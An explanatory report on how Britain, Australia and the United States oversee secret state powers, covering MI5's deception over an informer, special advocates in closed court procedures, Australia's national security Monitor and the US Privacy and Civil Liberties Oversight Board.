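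Yvette Cooper (2025), the Home Secretary at the time of the 2025 judgment, told Parliament that she accepted it and had ordered a review of how MI5 prepares its evidence. After Goldring reported, her successor, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5, according to CTV News' *MI5 lied to courts about a neo-Nazi informer*. By then, MI5 had apologised to Beth and paid her compensation to settle her claim.

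### Access and assurances

IPCO's inspectors had access to the file and drew the right conclusion from it, which MI5's own investigators failed to do in 2025. The problem arose during the routine fact-check of the draft, which allowed MI5 to replace the inspectors' conclusion with an assurance that no documents supported.

Every version of MI5's account depended on what Officer 2 had told his colleagues, though the account may have looked stronger because MI5 had already given it in court. Britain's several cleared overseers looked at the same calls, but they provided less protection than their number suggests because they all relied on one dishonest witness. They also did not pool what they knew. Chamberlain learned of Leveson's doubts only in 2025, although IPCO had De Simone's court statement when it completed its report.

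Carr and colleagues thought that neither the special advocates nor the Commissioner could pursue the matter after MI5's denial. That is fair to the advocates, who had only days before the hearing and could not freely discuss closed material with De Simone. It seems too generous to IPCO, which had a legal right to information and took more than a year to turn its draft into a final report. Questioning Officer 2 might have achieved little, since he was lying to his own colleagues. But De Simone had already read Witness A's statement, so IPCO could have asked him, without revealing anything secret, whether it was accurate. IPCO apparently did not ask him, since the BBC first heard about its findings in May 2025.

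IPCO could also have kept its finding and recorded MI5's denial next to it, so that readers knew the facts were in dispute. Leveson had judged the disclosure probable after weighing the documents, and a repeated denial without new evidence gave him little reason to change his mind. But the final version lent the Commissioner's authority to MI5's story, which in this respect made it worse than no report. Without De Simone's recording, that story would probably still be the official account.

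Caroline Wilson Palow of the campaign group Privacy International said in KIOS's *U.K. High Court slams MI5 over informant deception and lack of transparency* (2025) that MI5 has several overseers, but that they still place a huge amount of trust in it to report its own errors. The unlawful data storage that MI5 admitted to in 2019 supports her point.

There is also a reasonable case that oversight worked, though late. IPCO's inspection forced MI5 to change how it manages agents, which may matter more to people in Beth's position than whether MI5 kept to NCND. The special advocates asked the right questions within weeks of the first false statement. They later obtained the closed report that exposed the gaps in MI5's explanation, and the judges commended them for it. Goldring then used his access to establish who had lied and who had known, which no journalist could have done. But the special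 advocates' later success and Goldring's investigation came only after the BBC, which had no clearance, had proved the deception by producing its recording.

Before changing a finding, IPCO could ask agencies to follow the High Court's guidance on government evidence. Under that guidance, a statement an official makes on behalf of a whole agency should identify who supplied the information and how confident that person is. That person should also read and confirm the relevant passage, and the official should disclose whether anyone has tested it independently. In 2023, these steps would have shown that MI5's denial rested on one officer's memory of calls for which MI5 had no notes. They would also have made a named person answerable if the denial turned out to be false.

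## Special advocates in closed court proceedings

### Chahal and the 1997 Act

The special advocates whom MI5 misled over Agent X held a role that Parliament created in 1997, after Britain lost a case at the European Court of Human Rights. The case was brought by Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist whom the Home Secretary wanted to deport to India as a threat to national security. Chahal spent more than six years in detention while he fought the decision, and British courts would not examine the secret evidence against him. Three official advisers did read it, but Chahal had no right to a lawyer before them and received only an outline of the allegations. The Home Secretary could ignore their advice and did not have to disclose it.

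In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996) the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this panel was no substitute for a court. The judges accepted that some evidence might have to stay secret, but pointed to Canada, where a security-cleared lawyer questioned the government's witnesses while the person concerned was out of the room. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission Act 1997 adopted a similar arrangement for British immigration cases involving national security. It set up a commission to hear them and let the Law Officers, the government's chief legal advisers, appoint a special advocate for the excluded person.

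The appointments became controversial after 2001, when a new Act let the Home Secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if Britain could not deport them. The Law Officers who appointed the advocates also advised the ministers who ordered the detentions. Chamberlain recounted in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (2026) that some detainees distrusted the system so much that they refused to take part. After a committee of MPs investigated in 2004 and 2005, the government agreed that excluded people could nominate an advocate from a list of cleared lawyers, and nearly all have done so since.

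The government also opened a Special Advocates' Support Office in 2006. Its staff belong to the Government Legal Department but are supposed to act independently of colleagues there who represent the agencies in the same cases.

### Al Rawi and the extension to civil claims

At first, closed procedures existed only in particular fields, such as immigration and control orders. Former Guantánamo detainees then sued the British government for complicity in their mistreatment, and the government asked to defend itself partly with secret evidence. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011) the Supreme Court held that a court could not allow this in an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament gave it the power. By then the government had paid to settle the claims.

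Under the existing rules, ministers could protect a secret document by claiming public interest immunity. If the court agreed, neither side could use the document and the judge had to decide the case without it. Ministers complained that this forced them to settle claims they might have won. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), a review by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, describes another argument the government made at the time, that immunity could hide "disgraceful behaviour" by officials from anyone acting for the claimant, whereas in a closed procedure a special advocate would see the evidence.

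Fifty special advocates replied in June 2012 that the government had still not made its case for extending closed hearings, UK Human Rights Blog reported. They knew these hearings better than almost anyone, and they opposed an extension that would bring them more work. The obvious objection to a closed procedure is that only the claimant is denied the document, whereas public interest immunity keeps it from both sides.

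Parliament passed the Justice and Security Act the following year. It lets the High Court and the courts above it declare that a closed procedure may be used in a civil case. The court must find that someone would otherwise have to disclose material whose disclosure would harm national security, and that the declaration would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.

### One claim from start to finish

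Suppose a man sues MI6, claiming that it helped a foreign agency torture him. MI6's defence depends on secret reports, so the minister responsible applies for a closed procedure. The minister must notify the Attorney General at once, and can't rely on closed material at a hearing until the claimant has a special advocate.

The claimant nominates a special advocate. Officials then carry out a "taint check" to see whether the barrister has learned secrets in earlier closed cases that they might accidentally reveal to this claimant. Ouseley thought the check was reasonable but not always necessary. In *Closed material procedure* (2024), its response to his review, the UK government insisted on a check for every appointment. Whoever carries out the check has to give the Support Office reasons for objecting to a barrister, which makes it harder for an agency to exclude someone it merely finds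 troublesome.

Before reading any closed material, the advocate can speak freely with the claimant and his ordinary lawyers. This is the advocate's chance to ask the claimant where he travelled, whom he met and who might have informed on him. But nobody at the meeting knows what the secret reports contain, so they have to guess which details will matter.

The Support Office then delivers the closed papers to a safe in the advocate's chambers, if the building meets security standards. From this point the advocate may not discuss the case with the claimant or his lawyers without permission. They can still write to the advocate, who may acknowledge the letter but not answer it.

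An advocate who wants to ask the claimant a question has to seek the court's approval, and the government can object to the wording. Since 2016 an informal agreement has allowed advocates to send the question directly to the government's lawyers, who can approve it without going to court. Officials check the message for secrets in either case. The advocate therefore has to reveal the question to the opposing side, and may decide not to ask it. Some messages can go through a confidential channel, which the government agreed in 2024 to set out in formal court guidance.

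The advocate next argues for disclosure. Under the 2013 Act, the judge must let the government withhold anything whose disclosure would damage national security, however much it might help the claimant, but must also consider requiring a summary, known as a gist. The advocate goes through the closed papers to find passages that are already public or that the government could summarise safely.

The two sides can sometimes agree on disclosure without a ruling. The High Court's *R (Witness IIA126) v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026) concerned a claim against the chair of the public inquiry into alleged killings by British special forces. Special advocates for Afghan families settled all the interim issues with the chair, so the claimant received gists of some closed material and could use them in his case. The judge praised the advocates' work but described the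 public interest in keeping the remaining material secret as "extremely high".

The claimant and his lawyers attend the open part of the trial and leave before the closed part, in which the special advocate questions witnesses and argues on his behalf. The judge may then write both an open and a closed judgment, so a claimant who loses may never find out the main reason.

### The minimum disclosure rule

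In some kinds of cases, the excluded person has a right to know at least the core of the allegations, even if revealing it would harm national security. The rule comes from *A v United Kingdom*, a February 2009 decision of the European Court of Human Rights in a case brought by men whom Britain had detained under the 2001 Act. The Court thought that a special advocate could do a lot to make a closed hearing fair, but only if the detainee knew enough to give the advocate useful instructions.

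The Court therefore compared what the government had told each man. Some had received specific allegations, such as that they had bought particular telecommunications equipment or met named suspects at given places and times, and the Court found that they had been able to respond. The government had accused two others of raising money for groups linked to al-Qaeda. It disclosed evidence about the money but kept secret the evidence connecting it with terrorism. The Court ruled in favour of these two men because the secret evidence was what they needed to answer.

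Four months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the same reasoning to control orders in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*. It held that a person under a control order must be told enough about the allegations to give effective instructions, though not necessarily the source or every detail of the evidence. Lord Hoffmann thought the Strasbourg decision was wrong and agreed only because he felt bound to follow it. The Home Secretary later revoked AF's control order rather than disclose more to him.

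An invented case shows the difference between a gist that fails this test and one that passes. The Home Secretary restricts the movements of a man who runs a garage in Leeds. According to a secret report from an informant, he gave £3,150 to a courier for a terrorist group on 9 May. The government first offers this gist:

> You have given financial support to extremists overseas.

The man can deny this, but he can do little else. He doesn't know which year or which payment the government means. His advocate has read the informant's report but is not allowed to ask him what he was doing on 9 May. After the advocate objects, the judge requires something more specific:

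> In early May 2024, at your garage, you gave about £3,000 in cash to a man you knew as Daniel. You knew that he would pass it to a terrorist group in Syria.

With this gist, he may be able to show that he was abroad that week, or that Daniel had sold him a van. His own lawyers can look for the receipt and call witnesses. The gist leaves out the informant, the exact date and the exact sum. But if only three people were in the garage, he may still work out who reported him. The government must then choose between protecting its informant and relying on this allegation.

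### Where the rule does not apply

The minimum disclosure rule applies to detention, control orders and asset freezes because they severely affect a person's life. It does not cover someone who fails security vetting for a job. Judges have had to decide whether it applies to many kinds of case that fall between these in severity.

One case concerned Fahad Ansari, a solicitor who was representing Hamas in its attempt to overturn its ban in Britain. In August 2025 police stopped him at Holyhead port under the power to question travellers without suspicion, which Anderson had examined as Independent Reviewer. They copied his work phone. According to Computer Weekly's *Police do not have to explain to lawyer Fahad Ansari* (2026), the phone held 15 years of data, including confidential client material. Ansari believed that police had stopped him because of his work for Hamas, and asked the court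 for a gist of their reasons.

Chamberlain refused in March 2026. The Supreme Court had already held that the rule did not apply to a search under a warrant, and he compared the seizure to such a search. Neither changes a person's legal position, and if the search leads to a prosecution, the normal protections of a criminal trial apply. The police also didn't need to suspect Ansari of anything, so the court had to decide whether they had a lawful basis for the stop, not whether an allegation against him was true.

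The Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* explains that Chamberlain also rejected a middle standard that some earlier judges had favoured, calling it unprincipled and unworkable. Either the government must disclose the core of its case whatever the harm to security, or it can withhold everything harmful. A claimant can't gain the right to the core of the case by choosing a different remedy, because the same standard applies to damages and to orders for the future.

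This makes the law clearer, but it leaves anyone the police stop with a weaker claim to an explanation. Parliament let police use this power without suspicion, so the person they stop has no allegation to answer. In such cases the special advocate may be the only person on the claimant's side who learns why the police acted.

### How an advocate differs from a reviewer

A special advocate has to look for the weakest point in the government's case and contest it, even if the advocate finds the case convincing, so that the judge hears an opposing view. The Independent Reviewer, by contrast, can read a file and report that the government's reasons are convincing.

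In April 2024, special advocates won a challenge in closed proceedings on behalf of two people who did not know that the government had made a decision about them (Simon, 2025, *Divisional Court publishes CLOSED judgment in successful challenge*). The two, a judge and a journalist from Afghanistan, were on a leaked list of people connected with relocation to Britain, and the government had excluded them from the scheme it set up after the leak. A reviewer who found the same mistake could only have recommended that ministers reconsider.

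The public did not see that judgment until August 2025, almost 16 months later. An advocate's findings normally go into closed arguments and perhaps a closed judgment, and advocates do not publish reports on their cases. If the government settles a claim, there may be no judgment. A reviewer who discovers misconduct, however, can tell Parliament in an open report, even if the wording is vague.

A reviewer can also consult outsiders more easily, as Anderson did in 2016. A special advocate who reads that the client met a bomb-maker in Karachi can't simply ask the client whether he has ever been there.

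### Use in 2024 and 2025

The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) gives these figures for civil cases under the 2013 Act between 25 June 2024 and 24 June 2025:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications for a closed procedure | 13, of which ministers made 12 |
| Declarations allowing one | 16, including seven on applications from earlier years |
| Declarations revoked | 0 |
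| Final judgments on whether to allow a closed procedure | 3 closed, 3 open |
| Final judgments on the claims themselves | 5 closed, 6 open |

These numbers are small, but they exclude immigration appeals, terrorism restrictions and other fields with their own closed procedures. The cases vary widely and include claims about torture, Liberty's challenge to the Investigatory Powers Act, a dispute over arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and an investment company's challenge to a government order under the National Security and Investment Act.

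Many of the claims come from Northern Ireland and move very slowly. In one group of cases, 32 people are suing over the alleged crimes of a state agent inside the IRA. The police and the Ministry of Defence applied for a closed procedure in 2016, the High Court allowed it in 2022, and the cases were still going on in June 2025.

### The Ouseley review and the refusal of 2024

Parliament had required an independent review of the new procedure as soon as practicable after its first five years, which ended in June 2018. The government did not appoint Ouseley until February 2021. He finished within a year, but the government took almost another year to publish his report and a further 18 months to respond to it. His terms of reference covered how the procedure worked and excluded whether Parliament should have created it.

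The advocates gave him evidence in a joint submission in 2021. They complained mostly about practical obstacles, such as the lack of a searchable database of closed judgments. Both they and the government's lawyers had to rely on people who remembered old cases, but the government's lawyers were more likely to remember them because they appear in all of them. A library of paper copies at the Royal Courts of Justice had not solved the problem. Advocates in Northern Ireland also lacked basic facilities and support.

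According to the UK government, Ouseley concluded that the system was meeting its aims and that most of the fears critics had expressed in 2012 and 2013 had not come true. But he made 20 recommendations and described some as urgent.

Some advocates began refusing new cases while they waited for an answer. Angus McCullough, a special advocate for more than 20 years, announced in *The Special Advocate* (UK Human Rights Blog, October 2023) that he would take no new ones. His main reason was that poor support made an already unfair procedure more unfair than it had to be, but he also pointed out that pay rates had not changed since 2001. On 15 April 2024 another 25 advocates, including 16 King's Counsel, told the Attorney General that they could not "in good professional conscience" accept new appointments until the government dealt with the defects. UK Human Rights Blog reported that they were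 most of the practising advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The refusal put pressure on the government because ministers cannot rely on closed material at a hearing without a special advocate. If enough barristers refused, the government would lose the procedure it had created to defend itself. Excluded people might also have to accept a less experienced advocate than the one they wanted.

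The government replied to Ouseley on 29 May 2024, just before Parliament dissolved for an election. It promised:

- an electronic database of closed judgments and another of summaries;
- a support office in Belfast;
- more training for advocates;
- proposals to change the court rules so that advocates could set out a claimant's case in closed pleadings of their own.

The government gave no firm dates. It also rejected four recommendations, including one that would have let advocates attend mediation, where the parties try to settle a claim. It argued that mediation deals only with open matters and often takes place in rooms unsuitable for secret material.

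The security concern is fair, but the rest of the answer misses Ouseley's point. He wanted advocates to speak privately to the government's side about the strength of the closed case. Otherwise, a claimant may accept a low offer because he does not know that secret documents support him, while the people making the offer have read them. Ouseley had warned of "potential for unfairness". In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) called the reply a profound disappointment and said he would return only if the government carried out the recommendations.

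On 1 July 2024 almost every advocate on the list signed a letter to the Attorney General. UK Human Rights Blog (2024) reported that those who had refused new work said they would continue to refuse it, and nearly all the others said they were considering doing the same. After the election a few days later, Richard Hermer, who had acted in many cases with closed hearings, became Attorney General. McCullough welcomed his appointment and asked him to revisit the reply.

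There seems to have been no public announcement that the refusal is over, but new appointments have continued. Two advocates joined a major torture claim after the government applied for a closed procedure on 29 May 2024, though they may not have been among the 25. 1 Crown Office Row's *Jonathan Metzer appointed to Panel of Special Advocates* (2025) announced a new member of the panel and listed McCullough as still a member, which does not show that he was accepting cases. The 16 declarations in the year to June 2025 suggest that the refusal did not stop the system, and some advocates may have returned without saying so.

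The government has kept at least one of its promises. Its annual report for 2024/25 includes the detailed table of cases that Ouseley recommended. But the report came out in June 2026, a year after the period it covers, and Ouseley thought that even a six-month delay might be close to the legal limit.

### The files in Rachel Toney's safe

In January 2026, government staff opened a special advocate's safe while she was away and took her papers, after MI6 lawyers had pressed for their return. Chamberlain examined the episode in his *Al-Libi* ruling of 19 June 2026 (2026 EWHC 1524 (KB)).

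Abu Faraj al-Libi has been a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay for nearly 20 years. He says that the CIA tortured him at secret prisons, and that MI5 and MI6 sent questions for his interrogators although they knew or should have known about the torture. He nominated Tim Buley and Rachel Toney as his special advocates. Toney had already acted in a similar claim by another Guantánamo prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, which the government settled in July 2025. She still had closed files from that case and twice asked the Support Office to collect some of them, but nobody did.

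At hearings in November and December, Toney used those files to argue that the government should search as widely for documents about al-Libi as it had for Zubaydah. The government's barristers discussed the earlier case too, and nobody objected to her using the files. Chamberlain ruled in her favour on 16 December.

An MI6 caseworker had meanwhile told government lawyers that Toney "should not have access to that material". When the Support Office asked for the files in January, Toney replied that she would like to keep them until the next hearing, on 23 February, and might ask the judge for permission. An MI6 lawyer then wrote that MI6's trust in her "has been dented" and that the agency was considering reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. An MI5 lawyer suggested writing to the Attorney General, who appoints special advocates.

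At 14:08 on 20 January, a security officer at the Government Legal Department emailed Toney to say that staff would collect everything that day. She replied 23 minutes later that she was away, that staff would need her help to find the right papers, and that she did not agree to removing any advocate's notes. The officer had already set off and could not read his work email. He arrived at her chambers with someone from the Support Office and a member of the team representing the government against al-Libi. Her chambers' staff let them in. The visitors took the Zubaydah files and deleted the matching folder from her secure laptop.

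Toney could look at her papers three days later, but only while security officers watched. Beforehand, one of them said that she might have committed an offence under the Official Secrets Act if she had refused to hand over the material. On 6 February, Chamberlain ordered everything to be returned, with the government's consent. The head of the Government Legal Department apologised to Toney for what she called "a collective failure".

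The International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute (IBAHRI, 2026) condemned what it called a search and a seizure of privileged defence materials. Chamberlain's findings were milder in some respects. He found that the entry was lawful because the chambers' staff had allowed it, and that no government lawyer had read the papers, which staff had sealed in tamper-proof bags. He accepted that MI6 had general security reasons for objecting to the reuse of closed files, and declined to find that it had acted for an improper purpose. But he found that MI6's urgency "flowed directly" from Toney's use of the files in al-Libi's case.

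He made five criticisms:

- MI5, MI6 and, to a lesser extent, the Legal Department treated Toney as though she had done something wrong, when there had never been any basis for this. The idea of reporting her showed a "complete misunderstanding" of the litigation.
- Security staff believed that her notes belonged to them and that they could take them back at any time.
- The collection undermined the Support Office's independence. There was no need to rush, to go while Toney was out or to bring someone from the opposing legal team. The Support Office should have resisted all of this.
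- Nobody thought carefully enough about protecting confidential material, such as messages from al-Libi's lawyers and Toney's own notes on the closed evidence.
- Nobody considered that the safe might hold papers from other cases. Toney also worked for the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and the staff removed some of its files before realising their mistake and putting them back.

The government did not clearly drop its criticism of Toney until March, when Chamberlain asked its barrister directly whether Toney had acted improperly. Buley argued that advocates would now have reason to fear consequences for doing their job well. That seems right, since the threats came soon after Toney had won an argument, and she depended on the government for her clearance and future appointments. A reviewer who annoyed an agency could face similar pressure.

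In 2011 the Supreme Court approved the Support Office's position inside the Legal Department. Lord Mance reasoned that if the separation broke down, an advocate or judge would reveal it at once. Toney and Buley did raise the matter with the court within nine days. But that may do little to reassure an excluded person who has never met the judge and already distrusts the advocate's employers.

Chamberlain also ruled that advocates may use closed documents only in the case for which they received them, unless the court or whoever supplied the documents agrees. Advocates have sometimes used what they learned in one case to show that the government was withholding material in another. They can still do this with permission, but asking for it will alert the government.

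The Legal Department is drawing up rules on how its staff may store and collect closed papers, and has promised to consult the advocates as well as the intelligence agencies. Chamberlain said that, at a minimum, only people working for the Support Office should be allowed to collect the papers. He put off deciding whether the court should take further action until he had seen the resulting rules.

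## National copies in Australia and the United States

Australia and the United States both have permanent offices that read secret files and report publicly on them. Australia modelled its office on the British Independent Reviewer. The American office grew out of the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has five members rather than one, and it examines what the agencies do as well as the laws they work under.

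### The Australian Monitor

The Australian parliament created the post of Independent National Security Legislation Monitor in 2010. In a speech during the parliamentary debate, Hawke called the bill "our answer to the UK legislation" (*Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Bill 2010*). The Monitor works part-time and reviews whether counter-terrorism and national security laws are effective, proportionate and still necessary. The Monitor also checks whether officials use these laws for unrelated purposes but, like the British reviewer, does not handle individual complaints.

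Australia wrote into law much of what Britain leaves to custom. The Monitor's terms of office below are from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* (2021), and the newer rules on vacancies and staff are from the Federal Register of Legislation's *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* (2025).

| | British reviewer | Australian Monitor |
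|---|---|---|
| Choice | Home Secretary appoints | Governor-General appoints, after the Prime Minister consults the Leader of the Opposition |
| Term | Not in the statute | Up to three years, renewable once |
| Dismissal | No statutory limits | Only for misbehaviour, incapacity or a few other grounds, such as bankruptcy |
| Vacancy | No time limit | Government must fill it as soon as practicable |
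| Evidence | Access by convention | Power to hold hearings, summon people, question them on oath and obtain documents, backed by criminal offences |
| Help | A special adviser | Staff and contractors |

In November 2022 Jonathan Hall, then the British reviewer, debated the two models in London with a former Monitor, James Renwick. Renwick emphasised his power to compel evidence and the government's duty to publish his reports quickly. Hall wrote in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, that the British post had "No powers, no staff or premises", and that he preferred it that way.

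He thought the risk of a public outcry was enough to keep a British government sharing its secrets with the reviewer. He worried that a statutory power of access would need written limits, and that ministers might use the drafting to narrow the reviewer's remit. Officials might also start withholding anything the statute did not clearly require them to share. Hall pointed out that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has statutory powers and had still complained of poor cooperation from the agencies.

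That example shows that a legal right does not guarantee cooperation, but it does not show that convention works better. The Foreign Office's dispute with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner in 2024 provides evidence for both sides. As Hall had feared, officials refused to hand over documents by claiming they were outside the Commissioner's remit, but the Commissioner eventually used his formal powers to get them. Hall also limited his claim to Britain, where his predecessors had spent decades establishing the custom. A new office in another country would have no such custom to rely on.

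He found the Australian deadline for publication "harder to answer". British reports took three to four months to appear, and his best defence of the delay was that it gave ministers and police time to get used to his recommendations. His next two annual reports took much longer.

### Classified passages and the 30-day limit

Australia strengthened the office again in December 2025. The *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* (Parliament of Australia, 2025) requires a Monitor whose report contains sensitive information to also prepare a declassified version. The Monitor may consult the relevant ministers about what is sensitive but does not need their agreement. The Attorney-General must present the declassified version to both Houses within 15 sitting days or 30 days, whichever comes first.

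In Britain, the Home Office checks the Independent Reviewer's drafts for secrets, and the Prime Minister can cut passages from the Commissioner's annual report. The Australian Act gives the reviewer the first decision on what to leave out. This new procedure does not cover reviews that the Prime Minister or Attorney-General requests.

The Monitor must still keep other countries' secrets. The 2010 Act counts information from a foreign government as operationally sensitive if that government does not consent to its public disclosure. This puts originator control into statute, but the definition concerns what the public may see and does not itself stop the Monitor from reading the material.

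The 2025 Act also widened the Monitor's remit from a fixed list of laws to any federal law, so far as it relates to counter-terrorism or national security. This makes a borrowed power less likely to escape review, the problem Hall found in Britain's border security bill, though a government could still argue that the power is unrelated to national security.

### Jake Blight's review of the definition of terrorism

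The current Monitor, Jake Blight, began a review called "Defining Terrorism" in 2025. The Strategist's *Think you know terrorism when you see it* (2025) explains that, since 2002, Australia's legal definition of a terrorist act has required an intent both to coerce a government or intimidate the public and to advance a political, religious or ideological cause. More than 300 federal, state and territory laws rely on the definition, according to the Law Society Journal's *Ideology and terrorism*, so changing a few words could alter many offences and police powers.

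The criminal code does not define "ideology", and people apply the word differently. Blight published preliminary views before public hearings on 10 and 11 March 2026. INSLM's *Defining Terrorism*, the page for his paper on the word "ideological", describes the paper as a basis for discussion, not a final recommendation. His final report was due to reach the Attorney-General by September.

This method let critics respond while Blight could still change his mind, but it also exposed him to attack over ideas he had not adopted. In February he told a Senate committee that a clearer definition of ideology might make it unnecessary to mention religion separately. Two days later, in *Dangerous Proposal to Remove Religion from Terrorism Definition*, the MP Wallace (2026) accused him of making it easier to weaken the law. Blight had some protection because the Act does not list unpopular advice as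 a ground for dismissal.

Secret files probably mattered less here than legal skill, as with Hall's work on property damage. Blight's powers of compulsion would matter more in a review of how an agency used a secret power.

### The American Board

The 9/11 Commission, the American inquiry into the 2001 attacks, recommended a board within the executive branch to protect civil liberties. It reasoned that a government with new powers needed "an enhanced system of checks and balances", as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recounted. Congress first put the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in the Executive Office of the President. In 2007 it made the Board a separate agency and deleted a clause under which members served at the President's pleasure.

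The Board has a full-time chairman and four part-time members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, according to beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*. No more than three may belong to the same party. They serve six-year terms and can stay up to a year longer while they wait for a successor. The Board's statute gives it access to relevant executive branch records, including classified ones. It must publish its reports as far as the protection of classified information and other laws allow.

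The five members can publish their disagreements. A British or Australian report contains one person's conclusion, and readers learn about the arguments against it only if that person describes them.

### The 2014 report on telephone records

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the telephone records of most Americans. Thirteen senators then asked the Board to investigate. According to Free Government Information, they wanted an unclassified report so that Congress and the public could have "a long overdue debate". The government had by then declassified some of the court orders behind the programme, so the Board could openly discuss how the programme worked.

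PCLOB published its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* on 23 January 2014. Under secret court orders, phone companies sent the NSA new records every day showing which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. The NSA kept the records for five years. An analyst who reasonably suspected that a number was linked to terrorism could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number leads to 75 new ones, a single search reaches more than 420,000 numbers.

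The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain records relevant to an authorised investigation. The majority of the Board thought the programme went far beyond that power. Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* quotes their objection that the government was treating "essentially all telephone records" as relevant to essentially all international terrorism investigations. They also found no basis in the statute for ordering companies to hand over records of future calls.

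The Board then reviewed whether the programme had worked, using classified briefings and the government's own success stories. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

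The Board rejected officials' claim that the programme could have prevented the 2001 attacks by revealing that one of the hijackers was in California. The agencies already had information that could have led them to him but had failed to share it properly, and they did not need a nationwide database to trace one man's calls.

Two years later, Anderson reached the opposite verdict on Britain's bulk collection of communications records. The programmes, the evidence and the tests all differed. Anderson asked whether a power had contributed significantly at any stage of an agency's work, while the Board looked for a change in the outcome. A power can pass Anderson's test and fail the Board's, so the two reports do not necessarily contradict each other, but they show that a reviewer's choice of test can matter as much as access to the files.

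Three members concluded that the programme was illegal and should end. The other two, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed that it was illegal and would have kept it with more safeguards. All five agreed on ten other recommendations, including a shorter limit on how long the NSA could store the records. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report*, a post that relays newspaper coverage, mentions both the disagreement and the shared recommendations. The dissents made the report less decisive but gave readers reason to believe that nobody had suppressed the government's best arguments.

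The Senate Judiciary Committee questioned all five members that February. Its chairman, Patrick Leahy, said the report added to "the growing chorus" against the programme (*Statement of Senator Patrick Leahy*, 2014). In June 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The government could then ask the companies for data linked to a specific person or account.

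The report was only one cause of this change. A review group appointed by President Obama also wanted the NSA to stop holding the records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and the section was about to expire. Still, the Board had published a detailed account of a programme whose defenders could previously say that its successes were secret.

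### The removals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed the Board's Democratic members asking them to resign within two days. When they did not, the President dismissed them, JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reported. The three were Travis LeBlanc, Edward Felten and the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. The White House did not accuse them of any wrongdoing, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Swire Submits Amicus Brief*.

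One seat was already vacant, so the Board had only one member left. It needs at least three for a quorum, as the privacy group EPIC (2025) pointed out when it protested against the dismissals. The Board could therefore no longer take formal decisions, even though the President had not closed it, cut its budget or restricted its access to secrets.

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February, but Franklin did not join them. On 21 May, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. The statute did not list permitted grounds for dismissal, but he concluded from the Board's structure and purpose that Congress had meant to protect its members. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as writing that if the President could dismiss members at will, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee.

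The government appealed, and on 1 July three D.C. Circuit judges suspended Walton's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*, the judges reasoned that a law must explicitly restrict the President's power to dismiss officials of this rank, and that the Board's statute does not. Congress had deleted the clause that let the President dismiss members freely but had not added a protection in its place.

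In October 2025 the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not protect that agency's commissioners from dismissal without cause. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

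LeBlanc and Felten still have an argument. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power". The trade commission can sue companies and write rules, whereas the Board mainly investigates, advises and reports. But Roberts's examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, and the Board is not much like either. In October the Supreme Court declined to hear a dismissed labour board member's case, which Proskauer's *End Of The Line* (2026) took as a sign that the Court saw little reason to revisit the issue.

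The appeal judges heard arguments in November 2026. The members' lawyer relied on the changes Congress had made to the Board's statute, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

Even a complete victory in court might not get the Board working again. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia record, Walton's order protected LeBlanc's seat until January 2028 but Felten's only until January 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc's return alone would not restore a quorum, so the President and the Senate would probably have to fill other seats.

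### What the Board can still publish

The Board's staff can still investigate and write reports. In spring 2026, when Congress was about to decide whether to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the staff published a long report on it. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) summarised the staff's findings. The FBI's searches of this material for information about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5% complied with the latest rules. Almost two-thirds of the President's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained information from the programme. The staff also said that searches about Americans had helped stop threats to life and infrastructure, but worried that new rules might be discouraging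 agents from making proper searches.

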